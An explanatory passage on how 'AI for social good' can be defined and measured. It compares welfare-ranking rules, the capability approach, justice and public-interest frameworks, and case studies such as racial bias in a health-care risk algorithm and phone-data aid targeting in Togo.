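Jin and colleagues say that nobody can yet calculate these quantities exactly, and they advise against using the framework where the stakes are high. They offer it as a guide to thinking, using rough estimates. One unit they suggest is the quality-adjusted life year, which counts years of life but gives less weight to years in poor health.

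Even as a guide, the framework has a weakness when a possible benefit is extremely large. Jin and colleagues write that preventing human extinction could have an impact close to infinity, so it would deserve considerable effort even with a tiny chance of success. Infinity multiplied by any chance above zero is still infinity, so one far-fetched scheme to prevent extinction would outrank all work on hunger and disease. Rating the scheme by duties and character would not necessarily rule it out.

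The framework is also unclear about how to account for who benefits. The formula counts everyone's gains equally unless the team has already given some people's gains extra weight. A separate checklist covers which underprivileged groups a technology would help. Using it, Jin and colleagues judged that question-answering and dialogue systems mostly served better-off people and English speakers, since only about 48% of the world's population could afford the necessary devices. They do not explain how a low mark on the checklist should change a high score from the formula.

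### Two projects and four ways to rank them

Economists have studied this gap for decades, and *The Political Economy of AI* (Kasy, 2024) applies their approach to AI. It starts from the premise that an AI system maximises a single measurable objective, while people have different objectives. Some people therefore gain and others lose, so anyone who judges the system for society as a whole has to weigh the gains against the losses.

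A social welfare function is a rule for ranking possible results. In the version that Adler's *Social Welfare Functions and Health Policy* sets out, an analyst describes each result as a list of wellbeing numbers, one for each person, and the rule ranks the lists.

In an invented population of 1,500 people, 1,000 score 60 on a wellbeing scale and 500 score 20. A funder can afford one of two projects. Project X would raise the better-off group from 60 to 63, and Project Y would raise the worse-off group from 20 to 24.

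| Rule | Project X | Project Y | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total gain | 3,000 | 2,000 | X |
| Number of people who pass 62 | 1,000 | 0 | X |
| Level of the worst-off afterwards | 20 | 24 | Y |
| Gain in the sum of square roots | about 191 | about 213 | Y |

The utilitarian rule is to add up the gains, counting a point of wellbeing as equally valuable whoever receives it. The formulas of Jin and colleagues do the same if a team applies them without weights.

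Counting the people who pass a line is popular with programme managers because it is easy to report. The result depends heavily on where the line is. If the funder drew it at 22 instead of 62, Y would move 500 people across and X none. Philosophers who think having enough is what matters use a more careful rule. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025), gains above the threshold count only as a tie-breaker, and gains below it count for more the worse off a person is. With a threshold of 62, only two of X's three points per person count, so each project has 2,000 points that count. The extra weight for the worse-off then favours Y, whereas counting the people who pass 62 favours X.

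The third rule, which economists call leximin, compares the worst-off people first and considers the next worst-off only to break ties. Y would still rank higher under this rule if it raised just one person from 20 to 20.01. Adler calls the rule absolutist for this reason.

The square-root rule is an example of prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to gains for people who are worse off. Square roots grow more slowly as numbers rise, so a move from 20 to 24 adds 0.43 while a move from 60 to 63 adds only 0.19. Since X produces 3,000 points and Y 2,000, Y ranks higher whenever a point for the worse-off group counts for more than 1.5 points for the better-off group. Under the square-root rule, a point for the worse-off group counts for about 1.7, so Y ranks higher. A gentler prioritarian rule, which raises each wellbeing number to the power of 0.8, reduces this to about 1.2, so X ranks higher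 again.

"Priority to the worse off" is therefore incomplete as a definition until someone says how much priority, and opinions on that can differ widely. In a 1991 lecture, Derek Parfit discussed the case that made the idea prominent in philosophy, Thomas Nagel's example of a parent with two children, one healthy and one seriously ill. Moving to the suburbs would leave the healthy child at 25 and the ill child at 9. Moving to the city, where the ill child could get treatment, would leave them at 20 and 10. The total is higher in the suburbs, by 34 to 30, and Parfit offered priority for the worse-off child as a reason to choose the city. Under the square-root rule that favoured Y, the suburbs would still come out ahead, by 8.0 to 7.6. The city is justified only if a point for the ill child counts for more than five points for the healthy one.

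Adler stresses that choosing among such rules is an ethical decision, and that in government particular officials or institutions have the legal authority to make it. Voting does not remove the choice, because the result depends on who can vote. If all 1,500 people voted for the project that helped them, X would win by 1,000 to 500, but if only the worse-off group could vote, Y would win unanimously. Researchers can also work backwards from a programme's decisions to the weights that would justify them.

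Traditional cost-benefit analysis adds up what the effects are worth to people in money, rather than in wellbeing points. This tends to favour X. Suppose each better-off person would pay £300 for three points of wellbeing, and each worse-off person, with less to spend, would pay £60 for four. X is then worth £300,000 and Y £30,000, although Y gives each person more wellbeing. Analysts can correct for this by giving extra weight to poorer people's money, but Adler considers this an approximation that works less well for larger policies.

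Project Y meets both definitions of AI4SG, but Project X may meet only the 2020 one. X meets that definition if three extra points count as a socially preferable development, since it helps 1,000 people and harms nobody. But it also widens the gap between the groups from 40 points to 43, so it arguably fails the 2021 definition by amplifying a disparity. The wording of the 2021 definition does not limit its clause on disparities to unfair gaps, though someone could defend X by arguing for that reading.

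The difference matters most when Y is unavailable and the funder must choose between X and nothing. All four rules in the table rank X above nothing. So does a principle economists call Strong Pareto, which holds that a change is an improvement if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. But a funder who used the 2021 definition to decide what to fund would turn X down.

### Objections and replies

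Some critics would defend the funder because they consider the wider gap bad in itself. Parfit answered that if inequality is bad in itself, removing it must be good in one way, however that happens. If a disaster brought the better-off group down from 60 to 20, the gap would vanish, and these critics would have to consider that good in one way, although it helped nobody. Parfit called this the Levelling Down Objection. It doesn't apply to prioritarians, who care about how badly off people are and don't consider the gap bad in itself. Prioritarians can also answer the simpler complaint that a total doesn't reflect distribution. If a policy takes five points from someone at 60 and gives them to someone at 20, the total stays the same, but the change is an improvement under any prioritarian rule.

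Gaps can also do damage. People who have gained from X may outbid the others for housing or win more attention from officials. In principle, an accurate account of net benefit would already include this damage, because the worse-off group would fall below 20. But the damage may take years to appear, long after the evaluation has ended, while the gap is visible at once. The 2021 clause therefore seems useful as a warning to look for hidden losses, though it is harder to justify as a veto on a project that has none.

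Another objection is that some goods have no common scale. A patrol planner may save elephants but cost poor families their income from hunting, and there is no obvious way to compare the two. Wellbeing functions usually avoid this problem by leaving out animals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the literature on prioritarianism generally counts only human beings, and calls this problematic. The definitions of 2020 and 2021 include the natural world but do not explain how to weigh it against people.

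Even among people, the method works only if one person's wellbeing can be compared with another's, as Adler accepts. In *Social Welfare Function*, Pattanaik distinguishes this kind of social welfare function, which goes back to Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson, from a related one introduced by Kenneth Arrow. Arrow's function uses only each person's ranking of the options, and he proved that no rule for combining such rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions.

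Defenders reply that people make these comparisons anyway. A charity that spends its money on wardens instead of clinics has weighed elephants against patients, and stating the weight at least lets others challenge it. A rough weight is often enough. To choose Y, the funder need only believe that a point for the worse-off counts for more than 1.5 points for the better-off. This is a good answer when a decision is unavoidable, but it does not show that the final number measures anything real, and a team that publishes a single total for elephants, wages and privacy hides the judgements behind it.

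Rights raise a more serious difficulty, because a large enough benefit to many people could outweigh almost any wrong to one. For example, a health project might save lives by publishing patients' records without consent. *Designing AI for Social Good* by Cowls, King and colleagues, an earlier draft of the 2020 article, explains in a footnote that describing benefits as "offset" does not commit anyone to a utilitarian calculation. A project may do more good than harm and still violate a duty that holds whatever the consequences, in which case nobody is obliged to build it.

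Defenders of net benefit can accept this by treating rights as limits, first discarding projects that violate a right and then ranking the rest. A social welfare function allows this because it ranks outcomes and need not be the only test of which actions are permissible. Floridi's filters and the veto that Jin and colleagues propose have the same structure.

If some rights are absolute, someone has to decide which ones, and subtracting harm from benefit does not settle that. During the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa, mobile-phone records might have helped epidemiologists track the disease. Concerns about privacy, and about the records' commercial value to competitors, delayed their release. Floridi and colleagues describe the privacy concerns as valid and the case as a complex dilemma. An absolute right to privacy would have kept the records closed however many people died, but a right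 that gives way in an emergency is hard to distinguish from a harm that is given very heavy weight in the calculation.

Finally, a project may give people something they did not ask for. The three points that X adds could come from an app that makes users exercise more, and some of them might have preferred to be left alone. One reply is that the analyst has chosen the wrong measure of wellbeing. Adler's framework allows measures based on people's experiences, on whether they get what they want, or on a list of things that are good for anyone. If the analyst measures whether people get what they want, an unwanted improvement adds nothing to the total.

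This reply works for people who dislike the result, but not for those who like the result and object to how it came about. A patient may be glad to have taken her medicine and still resent the software that reminded her. Floridi and colleagues praise one reminder system for respecting patients' autonomy, though a patient who declines a prompt gets the same one again later. Under their third factor, designers should consult people and respect their right to ignore advice. This comes closer to meeting the objection because it gives people a say in the decision, which is separate from how much they gain.

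## Social good defined as capability, justice or public interest

A project can increase total wellbeing and still leave some people with fewer choices, strengthen one group's power over another, or bypass the public it claims to serve. Researchers have argued that each of these failures disqualifies a project as social good, however large its total benefit.

### Capability: what people are really free to do

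The capability approach, developed by the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, judges a policy by people's real freedom to do and be what they have reason to value. A functioning is something a person actually does or is, such as attending a clinic or being healthy, and a capability is the real opportunity to achieve it. Suppose two of the mothers in the telephone project miss a check-up, one because she preferred to stay home and the other because she could not afford the bus. Their functioning is the same, but only the mother who chose to stay home had the capability to attend.

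The capability approach looks beyond formal permission because a mother may be allowed to visit a clinic but unable to go. *Envisioning Communities* (Bondi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) explains that a capability depends on a person's own skills and traits, the resources she can use, and her surroundings. A project could therefore help her by teaching her something, paying her fare or bringing a clinic nearer.

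Bondi and colleagues, computer scientists and a philosopher at Harvard, used the capability approach to define social good and to design a procedure called PACT (Participatory Approach to enable Capabilities in communiTies). By their definition, a project contributes to social good only if it "takes concrete steps toward empowering all members of the affected community" to live in ways they have reason to value.

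Bondi and colleagues argue against maximising total benefit partly on familiar grounds of distribution and rights, and partly because what people want depends on what they have learned to expect. A woman whose family has never let her handle money may not ask for a bank account, so a survey of her wishes would record no loss. They also compare maximising a total to training a model on data in which one class is rare, where the model can score well overall while getting the rare cases wrong. This comparison is a little unfair to utilitarians, because in their total a severe loss to a few people can outweigh a slight gain to many. It applies better to projects that only count how many people benefit.

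They would accept, for example, a system that answers blind people's questions about their surroundings. They would reject a predictive policing system that reduced robberies in most of a city but left people in already heavily policed districts less free than before.

### Whether a project can empower every member

Taken literally, "all members" is a very demanding condition. In the telephone project, each month's 500 calls do nothing for the other 9,500 mothers. Neither of the funder's options, Project X for the better-off and Project Y for the worse-off, would meet the condition if both groups belonged to one community.

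Designers can make the condition easier to meet by defining the community more narrowly. The system for blind people gives nothing to their sighted neighbours, so it qualifies only if the neighbours do not count as affected. That seems reasonable in this case, but a careless team could exclude the 9,500 mothers in the same way.

Elsewhere, Bondi and colleagues give milder conditions that are easier to apply. They suggest measuring social good by how much a project adds to people's freedoms, especially those of marginalised groups, which makes it a matter of degree. They also say that a project does not count as social good if its local gains reduce other people's ability to choose the lives they value. Under these conditions, a project could help some people first if it took no real freedom from the rest. The telephone project could pass if the charity shared out its calls fairly over the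 year. This is probably the most defensible version of PACT, but it requires much less than empowering everyone.

### Who lists the capabilities

Nussbaum proposed ten central capabilities, including bodily integrity (security against violence and freedom of movement) and control over one's environment (political participation, property and dignified work). Bondi and colleagues instead follow Sen's view that each community should choose its own list by consensus, and much of PACT is a procedure for reaching that consensus.

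In the process Bondi and colleagues propose, designers and their initial partners identify everyone the project will affect and make every effort to include at least one member of each group as a partner or on an advisory panel. They add any group they missed and compensate people for their time. A moderator helps the participants discuss which functionings people want and which matter most to the most vulnerable. They also look for "fertile" functionings, which help to secure others, as reading helps a person to find work. Community representatives can end the project at any point. If it goes ahead, the community judges the results, including whether anyone has lost capabilities. Bondi and colleagues admit that capabilities are hard to measure and do not endorse a method for measuring them.

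A simple vote is too risky under PACT, because a majority might approve a heavily polluting factory beside a river over the objections of the people who live there. PACT gives those objections extra protection, on the principle that nobody's basic entitlements should be sacrificed to increase overall welfare.

However, the point about preferences also counts against consensus. If people's wishes adapt to their circumstances, their agreements may too. A village panel might leave women's property off the list because nobody on it expected women to own any. Nussbaum's list would give an outsider grounds to object, but then an outsider would be deciding what matters in the village. Bondi and colleagues rely on open discussion and giving priority to the most vulnerable. This may help, though a lone woman on a panel with her landlord and her employer may not feel free to speak. PACT also seems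 to need at least a short list, because a rule that protects basic entitlements requires someone to say which entitlements are basic.

The panel does not represent animals. Bondi and colleagues imagine designers who want to prevent elephant poaching in a community that considers hunting elephants acceptable. They say the project may have to end if discussion does not resolve the disagreement. The anti-poaching patrol planner, a standard example of AI4SG, could therefore fail this test because the local community objects to it, even if it saved many elephants.

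Critics of the capability approach also argue that it pays too little attention to institutions and social structures, and so cannot account for imbalances of power. Bondi and colleagues reply that what people can do and be already depends on institutions and on relations between groups, so describing their capabilities also describes their power. This answers part of the criticism, but people can gain opportunities without gaining any control over whoever provides them. For example, a city could give tenants an app for reporting repairs and shut it down a year later.

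### Justice: who gains power over whom

Green (2026), in *Ben Green on Algorithmic Realism*, welcomes technology that protects low-income renters from harassment by their landlords. Such a tool is meant to take power away from landlords, who are also part of the community that a housing project affects. PACT can accommodate the tool only if harassing a tenant is not a freedom that anyone has reason to value, whereas Green sees the shift in power as the reason to build it.

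In *Data Science as Political Action*, Green asks data scientists to consider whether giving a system to a particular partner would challenge oppression and inequality or entrench them. The essay uses sociologist Patricia Hill Collins's definition of oppression as an unjust situation in which one group systematically denies another access to society's resources over a long period. A project can fail this test even if its total benefit is large. Green does not claim that there is one best definition of social good.

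Green's book *Algorithmic Realism*, which MIT Press published in October 2026, is a practical guide to working this way. It contrasts judging an algorithm by its mathematical properties ("formalism") with judging it by its effects ("realism"). Green's slide presentation of the argument, also titled *Algorithmic Realism*, replaces the question of whether an algorithm is fair with whether it reduces social and material inequality.

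Green's work in Memphis is part of the case for this change. As a member of the Chicago Data Science for Social Good programme, Green helped the city predict which properties needed investment. Green told Hendrix (2026), in *A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice*, that the project's web platform stopped working soon after the team handed it over, because the city lacked the resources to maintain it. The city also didn't have the money to renovate or demolish the buildings, so a more accurate model would have made no difference.

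A later project with Boston's emergency medical service went better. According to Guillaud (2026), in *Pour un réalisme algorithmique*, the service wanted its ambulances to arrive faster. Green found that crews were making many trips to people who needed social services more than urgent medical care. These trips were mostly in certain neighbourhoods and peaked in the late afternoon and early evening. The city created a dedicated team to handle them, which improved care for these people and freed ambulances for medical emergencies. The data analysis was useful because it led the service to redefine the problem instead of looking for a better way to distribute ambulances.

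Green's political argument is that a small improvement can make a larger one harder to achieve. Under cash bail in the United States, defendants pay money to stay out of jail before trial. Some reformers wanted to replace it with scores that predict whether a defendant will be rearrested or miss a court date. Green rejects even accurate and fair scores because they can lend legitimacy to jailing people before trial. He favours ending both cash bail and pretrial detention. He compares the usual approach to a greedy algorithm, which takes the best available step each time and may get stuck at a result far short of the best one possible.

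By contrast, Green approves of the model that flags police officers at risk of harmful incidents, because it is used to examine the conduct of people with authority over others. The choice of partner can also matter, because an algorithm's list of names could pass the test if a social service used it but fail if the police did. In a later instalment of the 2026 interview, Green recalls working on an algorithm to help prevent gun violence while police departments were using similar systems to arrest the people at risk instead of supporting them.

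### Whether this is just another group's politics

Someone who believes that courts should hold some defendants before trial will see abolition as Green's own politics. Green replies that data scientists cannot avoid taking a side, because a project that accepts existing institutions helps to preserve them. For example, employers steal far more by withholding wages than all other thieves combined, but discussions of predictive policing leave out wage theft. A team that builds a predictive policing tool from ordinary crime data has accepted a view of which crimes matter.

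This is a good reply to people who claim to be neutral, but it does not show that Green's side is right. Collins's definition does not show this either, because it describes oppression as unjust and people disagree about which inequalities are unjust. Asking whether an algorithm reduces inequality is more concrete, but, as Parfit objected, inequality can fall because the better-off lose and nobody gains.

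Green also says that designers who advocate a position must respect and encourage democratic deliberation. Green concedes that even data scientists with anti-oppressive ideals can act coercively if their work does not reflect what communities need and want. This is a stronger answer to the charge of imposing one's politics, but it means the public may reject Green's conclusions. In 2018 surveys cited in the essay, 71% of New York voters supported ending pretrial jail for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies. Nationally, 46% supported ending cash bail and 24% opposed it. Neither result shows support for ending all pretrial detention. If residents debated the question and chose to keep detention for violent charges, Green would have to give up either the conclusion or some respect for deliberation.

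While reformers hold out for abolition, defendants whom a risk score would have released this month stay in jail. Green argues that reformers should compare risk scores with other reforms as well as with cash bail. That is fair if the other reforms have a realistic chance. If they do not, the score may be the best help available to people already in jail, and the case against it depends on a prediction that it will delay something better.

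### Public interest: a case made in public

Two researchers at the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin put more weight on how a project reaches its decisions. In 2022 they proposed that an AI system must meet five conditions to serve the public interest, and hence to be socially good:

- **Public justification.** Those responsible explain how the system will help with a shared problem and why it is better than the alternatives. Profit cannot be its main objective.
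- **Equality.** The system serves equality and human rights, or at the very least does not undermine them.
- **Deliberation.** The people it concerns can discuss it or take part in its design.
- **Technical safeguards.** These cover the quality of the data, accuracy, privacy, safety and security.
- **Openness to validation.** Outsiders can inspect the system and check its results.

HIIG has since added sustainability to the list. The Berlin researchers rely on a process because they think no team, however skilled or diverse, can determine the public interest by itself. They draw on the philosopher John Dewey, who believed that people can find shared interests by arguing with open minds and sometimes changing their views. The public interest may differ from case to case and change over time within one case.

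They would exclude SyRI, a system that the Dutch social affairs ministry used between 2014 and 2019 to look for welfare and tax fraud. It combined personal data from many sources and mainly targeted poor neighbourhoods. The government withheld details because it said fraudsters could exploit them. In February 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the system because it violated the right to private and family life. Nobody in the case disputed that detecting fraud was in the public interest, but SyRI had failed to detect it, so the intrusion had brought no public benefit.

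The Berlin researchers would accept UNICEF's Project Connect, which finds schools in satellite images and maps their internet access. By the time of their analysis, it had added accurate locations for 23,100 schools in eight countries, and its data were open to anyone. Its record on deliberation was weaker. The researchers credited it with publishing detailed information and direct contacts, but conceded that it was hard to tell whether affected citizens could engage meaningfully. If that is enough, a project can come close to meeting the deliberation condition by putting information and contact details online.

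The institute's collection of projects has much looser criteria for inclusion. *Public Interest AI Projects Dataset* (Züger, Asghari and Lübbert, 2025) includes projects that are not primarily driven by profit and that serve a public's long-term survival and wellbeing, a definition from the scholar Barry Bozeman. The researchers found projects through professional contacts and by following links from the first 20 results of web searches, and they warn that the sample is not representative. They sorted the projects by SDG, with an extra category for those that fit none.

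HIIG's *Artificial intelligence with purpose* (2025) describes two of the entries. SEACLEAR, an EU-funded project, uses robots and AI to find litter on the seabed. Simba, the institute's own free tool, simplifies text for people with learning difficulties or limited German. Both sound useful, but their teams did not have to show that anyone else had debated them. The dataset records each project's funding, location, technology and owner, among other things, but has no column for deliberation or outside scrutiny. Researchers can use it to see what sorts of projects exist, but not to count how many meet the five conditions.

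The rule against profit is also debatable, because a company's cheap diagnostic tool might reach more patients than any charity's. HIIG reports that profit motives often conflict with the common good, or are at least in tension with it. In Züger's *Interview with Ulrike Klinger and Philipp Hacker* (2024), the two professors warn that this misalignment could turn "public interest AI" into a marketing label. These concerns justify examining a company's claims closely, but they do not show that patients benefit less from its tool.

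*Contesting the public interest in AI governance* raises a more serious objection to deliberation itself. It points out that companies seeking public input rely heavily on models of democracy that promote orderly discussion and rational consensus, and argues that people also need room to contest decisions. For instance, an official panel on SyRI might have agreed on better privacy rules while welfare claimants who were not on the panel wanted the system scrapped.

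The Berlin framework partly allows for this, because its openness condition includes a direct channel to people who can change the system or shut it down. But those people can ignore a complaint, and SyRI ended only because several campaigning organisations took the government to court.

### Sustainability as the focus of the field

In *AI for Whom?*, Moorosi, Sefala and Luccioni (2023) proposed refocusing AI for social good on sustainability, considered from several angles, so that the field would take its own impacts into account. One such impact is the energy a model uses. The Memphis platform suggests that maintenance is another angle, since a tool its owner cannot maintain will not help anyone for long.

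Sustainability alone cannot define social good, because it does not settle what is worth sustaining. Running SyRI on wind power for decades would not have made it good for society. Sustainability is more convincing as an extra condition, which is how HIIG uses it. A team that has shown its project to be worthwhile should also show that the project can last without unacceptable harm to the environment.

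### One contact-tracing app, three verdicts

During the COVID-19 pandemic, developers built apps to trace the contacts of infected people. Bondi and colleagues use these apps as an example of technology that could greatly benefit public health but also threatens privacy, and with it free expression and personal autonomy. A city's app could reduce infections, for instance, but store records of everywhere its users go, which the police could then request.

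The app improves most residents' chances of staying healthy, but a woman hiding from a violent former partner, or a migrant without papers, may no longer feel safe going out. Under PACT, the app as built therefore fails, even if only a few people are affected. A panel that included them might agree on a version that recorded only which phones had been close together and deleted the records after two weeks. If no version were acceptable to everyone, the city might have to abandon the app. Some people would then catch an infection that the app would have prevented, and they might also be among the most vulnerable. PACT gives the city clear advice about whom to consult, but much less about what to do if they cannot agree.

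The result of Green's test depends on who is falling ill and who gets the records. Fewer infections would reduce an inequality if the disease mainly affects low-paid workers who cannot work from home, but the app would entrench another if the police mainly use the records in neighbourhoods they already watch closely. The test offers no way to weigh one inequality against the other, so the obvious step is to keep the records from the police. The city should also compare the app with measures that need no new technology, such as paid sick leave.

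To meet the public-interest conditions, the city would have to explain why the app was better than hiring more contact tracers. Residents would need a chance to debate it, and independent experts would need to check both the fall in infections and who had seen the data. An app that still revealed some movements might pass if it respected people's rights and had strong safeguards. The same app would fail if another city built it in secret, even with the same safeguards and the same effect on infections. The Berlin researchers can defend this difference on the grounds that people in the second city had no chance to question the app or refuse it, though someone who counts only infections and privacy losses will find it hard to accept.

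## Turning a stated good into a number

Whether a project defines social good as "capability", "the public interest" or something else, someone has to turn that definition into quantities before software can rank or select people. This usually takes about six decisions, and different people often make the early and later ones.

### From a value to a cut-off

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The help is expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to choose who gets it. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one of the most widely used and covers almost every step from the value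 to the cut-off.

Whoever runs and pays for the programme decides what good it should do. Here, that was better care for very sick people and lower costs. Pursuing one aim often serves the other, but a patient can suffer a great deal without costing much, and those in charge may overlook that patient if they have not said which aim comes first.

The next step is to define the construct, the quality that makes a patient a good candidate. Ideally, this is how much the patient would benefit from the extra help. Benefit is hard to predict, so health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. That is plausible but not always true. Someone in the last weeks of a terminal illness has very great needs but might gain less from a nurse's regular calls than someone with newly diagnosed diabetes.

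The developer then has to choose an observable indicator of need. Diagnoses, laboratory results and emergency visits are all candidates. The industry mostly chose spending, which insurers already record in detail but which leaves out any need that never led to a bill.

The label is the exact quantity the model learns to predict, and the developer's data scientists usually choose it. In this case it was a patient's total medical costs in the following year. The data scientists could have used the same billing records to predict only the costs of emergencies, which would have produced a different list of patients. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice of label perhaps the most important decision in building such a system.

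The objective function is the formula that training minimizes or maximizes. Engineers often choose a standard one without much discussion. A common one squares each error, so a $10,000 error counts a hundred times as much as a $1,000 error. With costs as the label, training would then mostly reduce errors for very expensive patients.

Finally, someone sets the cut-off for action, usually the organisation that pays for the places. In the health system that the researchers studied, patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified automatically. Doctors received information about those above the 55th and considered whether to enrol them. A percentile cut-off fixes the share of patients in each group, however ill they are, so if everyone became sicker next year, the software would still put only 3% of them in the top group.

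By this point, the goal has changed from "help the people who would benefit most" to "enrol the 3% whom we expect to cost the most next year". There was a reason for each change, but few doctors would have agreed that the two goals mean the same thing.

### Testing the translation

Social scientists have long had ways to check such replacements, and *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) adapted them for computing. The two main tests are reliability, whether a measure gives similar results when the thing it measures has not changed, and validity, whether it measures the right thing.

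Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years of experience, scored 6 out of 100 in a model that rated teachers by changes in their pupils' test results. The next year he scored 96. Teaching is very unlikely to change that much in a year, so the score was unreliable.

Some reliability failures are easy to find in advance. Britain's Universal Credit system added up a claimant's wages over monthly periods set by the date they applied. If a claimant was paid £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April, both payments could fall in the same period, and the system would treat the claimant as earning £2,000 a month and cut their benefit. Jacobs and Wallach point out that the developers could have caught this by moving the start date and checking whether the income figure changed.

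Repeating a measurement helps only when the errors are random. If ten people measure your height with a ruler, their mistakes will mostly cancel out. But men on dating websites exaggerate their height more often than women do, and by more, so collecting another million profiles would make the estimated height difference between men and women very precise but still wrong.

COMPAS, which American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, illustrates a failure of validity. It defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. But police arrest some innocent people and never catch some who commit crimes, so even a tool that predicted arrests perfectly would predict crime poorly, and it would do worst where police patrol most heavily.

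Jacobs and Wallach divide validity into seven aspects, which they treat as matters of degree:

- Face validity: the results look plausible.
- Content validity: the measure covers everything relevant to the construct and nothing else.
- Convergent validity: it agrees with other measures that have already proved sound.
- Discriminant validity: it does not pick up some different quality by accident.
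- Predictive validity: it predicts related facts that nobody used to build it.
- Hypothesis validity: it supports what researchers have good reason to believe about the construct.
- Consequential validity: its effects on the world, once people use it, are ones we can accept.

A measure can do well on one of these kinds of validity for a bad reason. COMPAS scores would probably agree with a rival product's, but if both products used arrests, their agreement would show only that they shared a mistake. Consequential validity differs from the others because it brings a moral judgement into measurement. A kitchen designer may measure a client's standing height accurately and still build a worktop that the client cannot use from a wheelchair.

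Some evaluators now use a language model to score projects, but this doesn't remove any of these problems. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies much the same list to models used as judges. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) notes that generative systems are sensitive to prompt wording. If a small change in wording moves a project's score from 6 to 96, the evaluator has Clifford's problem again.

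### Illness measured by spending

The care-management software passed the test its makers cared about, since Black and White patients went on to have roughly the same costs at every level of predicted risk. The software did not use race. Obermeyer and colleagues had records from a large academic hospital for 2013 to 2015, covering 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients. They also had the software's inputs, scores and objective, which outsiders rarely see.

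Black patients were more ill than White patients with the same score. At the score where enrolment became automatic, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients, and worse blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the health system spent $1,801 less per year on Black patients, so an accurate forecast of spending had to underestimate how ill they were. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but poorer patients may still struggle to get time off work or transport to a clinic. The researchers also cite evidence of distrust and of doctors treating Black patients differently.

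To see how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three new models in the same way on the same data, changing only what each one predicted. They looked at the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Label | Black patients in the top group | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
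| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The share of Black patients nearly doubled between the first model and the last, but the last model's group accounted for somewhat less of the spending. That difference matters much more to a programme that exists mainly to save money than to one that exists to help the sick.

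Two better-known figures from the same article, 17.7% and 46.5%, come from a simulation, not from a change of label. The researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. The second figure shows how large the gap was, and none of the models they trained closed it.

The doctors who reviewed patients before enrolment did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random within each level of risk would have given 18.3%, and the difference could easily be chance. Picking the sickest patients at each level would have given 26.9%.

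The better label, a count of recorded conditions, probably still understates illness among people with the least access to care, because a patient has to see a doctor to get a diagnosis.

After the study, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering about 3.7 million patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it tried a label that combined health with cost, and the excess fell 84% to 7,758. This was a first experiment, and the researchers described wider release of an improved product as a goal.

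Other researchers have since used the case to develop routine checks. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* includes a question about whether the outcome a model predicts is a suitable proxy for patients' needs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that identified the least biased of the three labels from only 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data. A hospital could therefore run the check before building anything.

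*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* returns to the same case and argues that, when the label is a flawed proxy, extra information can make a model better at predicting the flaw, though developers usually assume that more information improves a model. Suppose people's addresses are a poor guide to how ill they are but a good guide to how close they live to a clinic. Adding addresses would improve predictions of spending but could worsen the choice of whom to help.

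A US federal rule from May 2024 bans discrimination by tools that support decisions about patient care, and gave health systems until May 2025 to comply. *The future of algorithmic nondiscrimination* (La Cava, Cohen and Aysola, 2025) warns that political uncertainty about enforcement makes long-term planning difficult. The National Health Law Program's *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms* notes that many tools used in health care fall outside the rule's definition.

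### What counts as poor in Togo and Jordan

Governments that hand out cash face a similar difficulty, because many poor people have no payslip or tax record. In 2020 Togo wanted to send emergency payments to its poorest citizens but had no register of who they were. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes how the government and the charity GiveDirectly decided whom to pay. They first chose the 100 poorest districts, partly from satellite images, and then used mobile-phone records to choose people within them.

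The researchers had surveyed a sample of phone users about their homes and possessions and used the answers to estimate how much each person consumed. They then trained a model to identify which patterns of phone use went with low estimates. For the payments, "poor" therefore meant using a phone the way people with few possessions did. Nobody had measured these people's consumption directly, so phone use was a proxy for an estimate that was itself based on a proxy.

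Choosing recipients by phone data left out 4 to 21% fewer of the people who should have been paid than the geographic methods that Togo's government had considered and could have used that year. It would have left out 9 to 35% more than a full register of households, which Togo did not have and would have needed several years to prepare. The people missed included poor people whose calls resembled those of richer people, and anyone without the SIM card or voter registration needed to claim.

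In a later randomised trial of the programme by some of the same researchers, *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces*, people who received the money reported better food security and mental health in surveys, but estimates of their welfare from phone data did not pick up the improvement. The phone records could distinguish richer people from poorer ones, but could not detect a small improvement in a poor person's life.

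*Automated Neglect* (Human Rights Watch, 2023) examines Takaful, a cash programme in Jordan that the World Bank helped to fund and that defined poverty through a formula. The programme first excluded families that failed basic tests, such as those that owned a car less than five years old. It then ranked the remaining families using 57 indicators, including household size and water and electricity use. It counted a family as poor if its score was low enough for the budget to cover it.

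Several indicators could count against people for being poor. A family with an old refrigerator and a badly insulated house may use more electricity than a richer one. In a village without good services, a household may need a car to fetch water even if it can barely afford the fuel. Human Rights Watch argued for replacing this kind of ranking with social protection for everyone. That would avoid such mistakes but require either a much larger budget or smaller payments.

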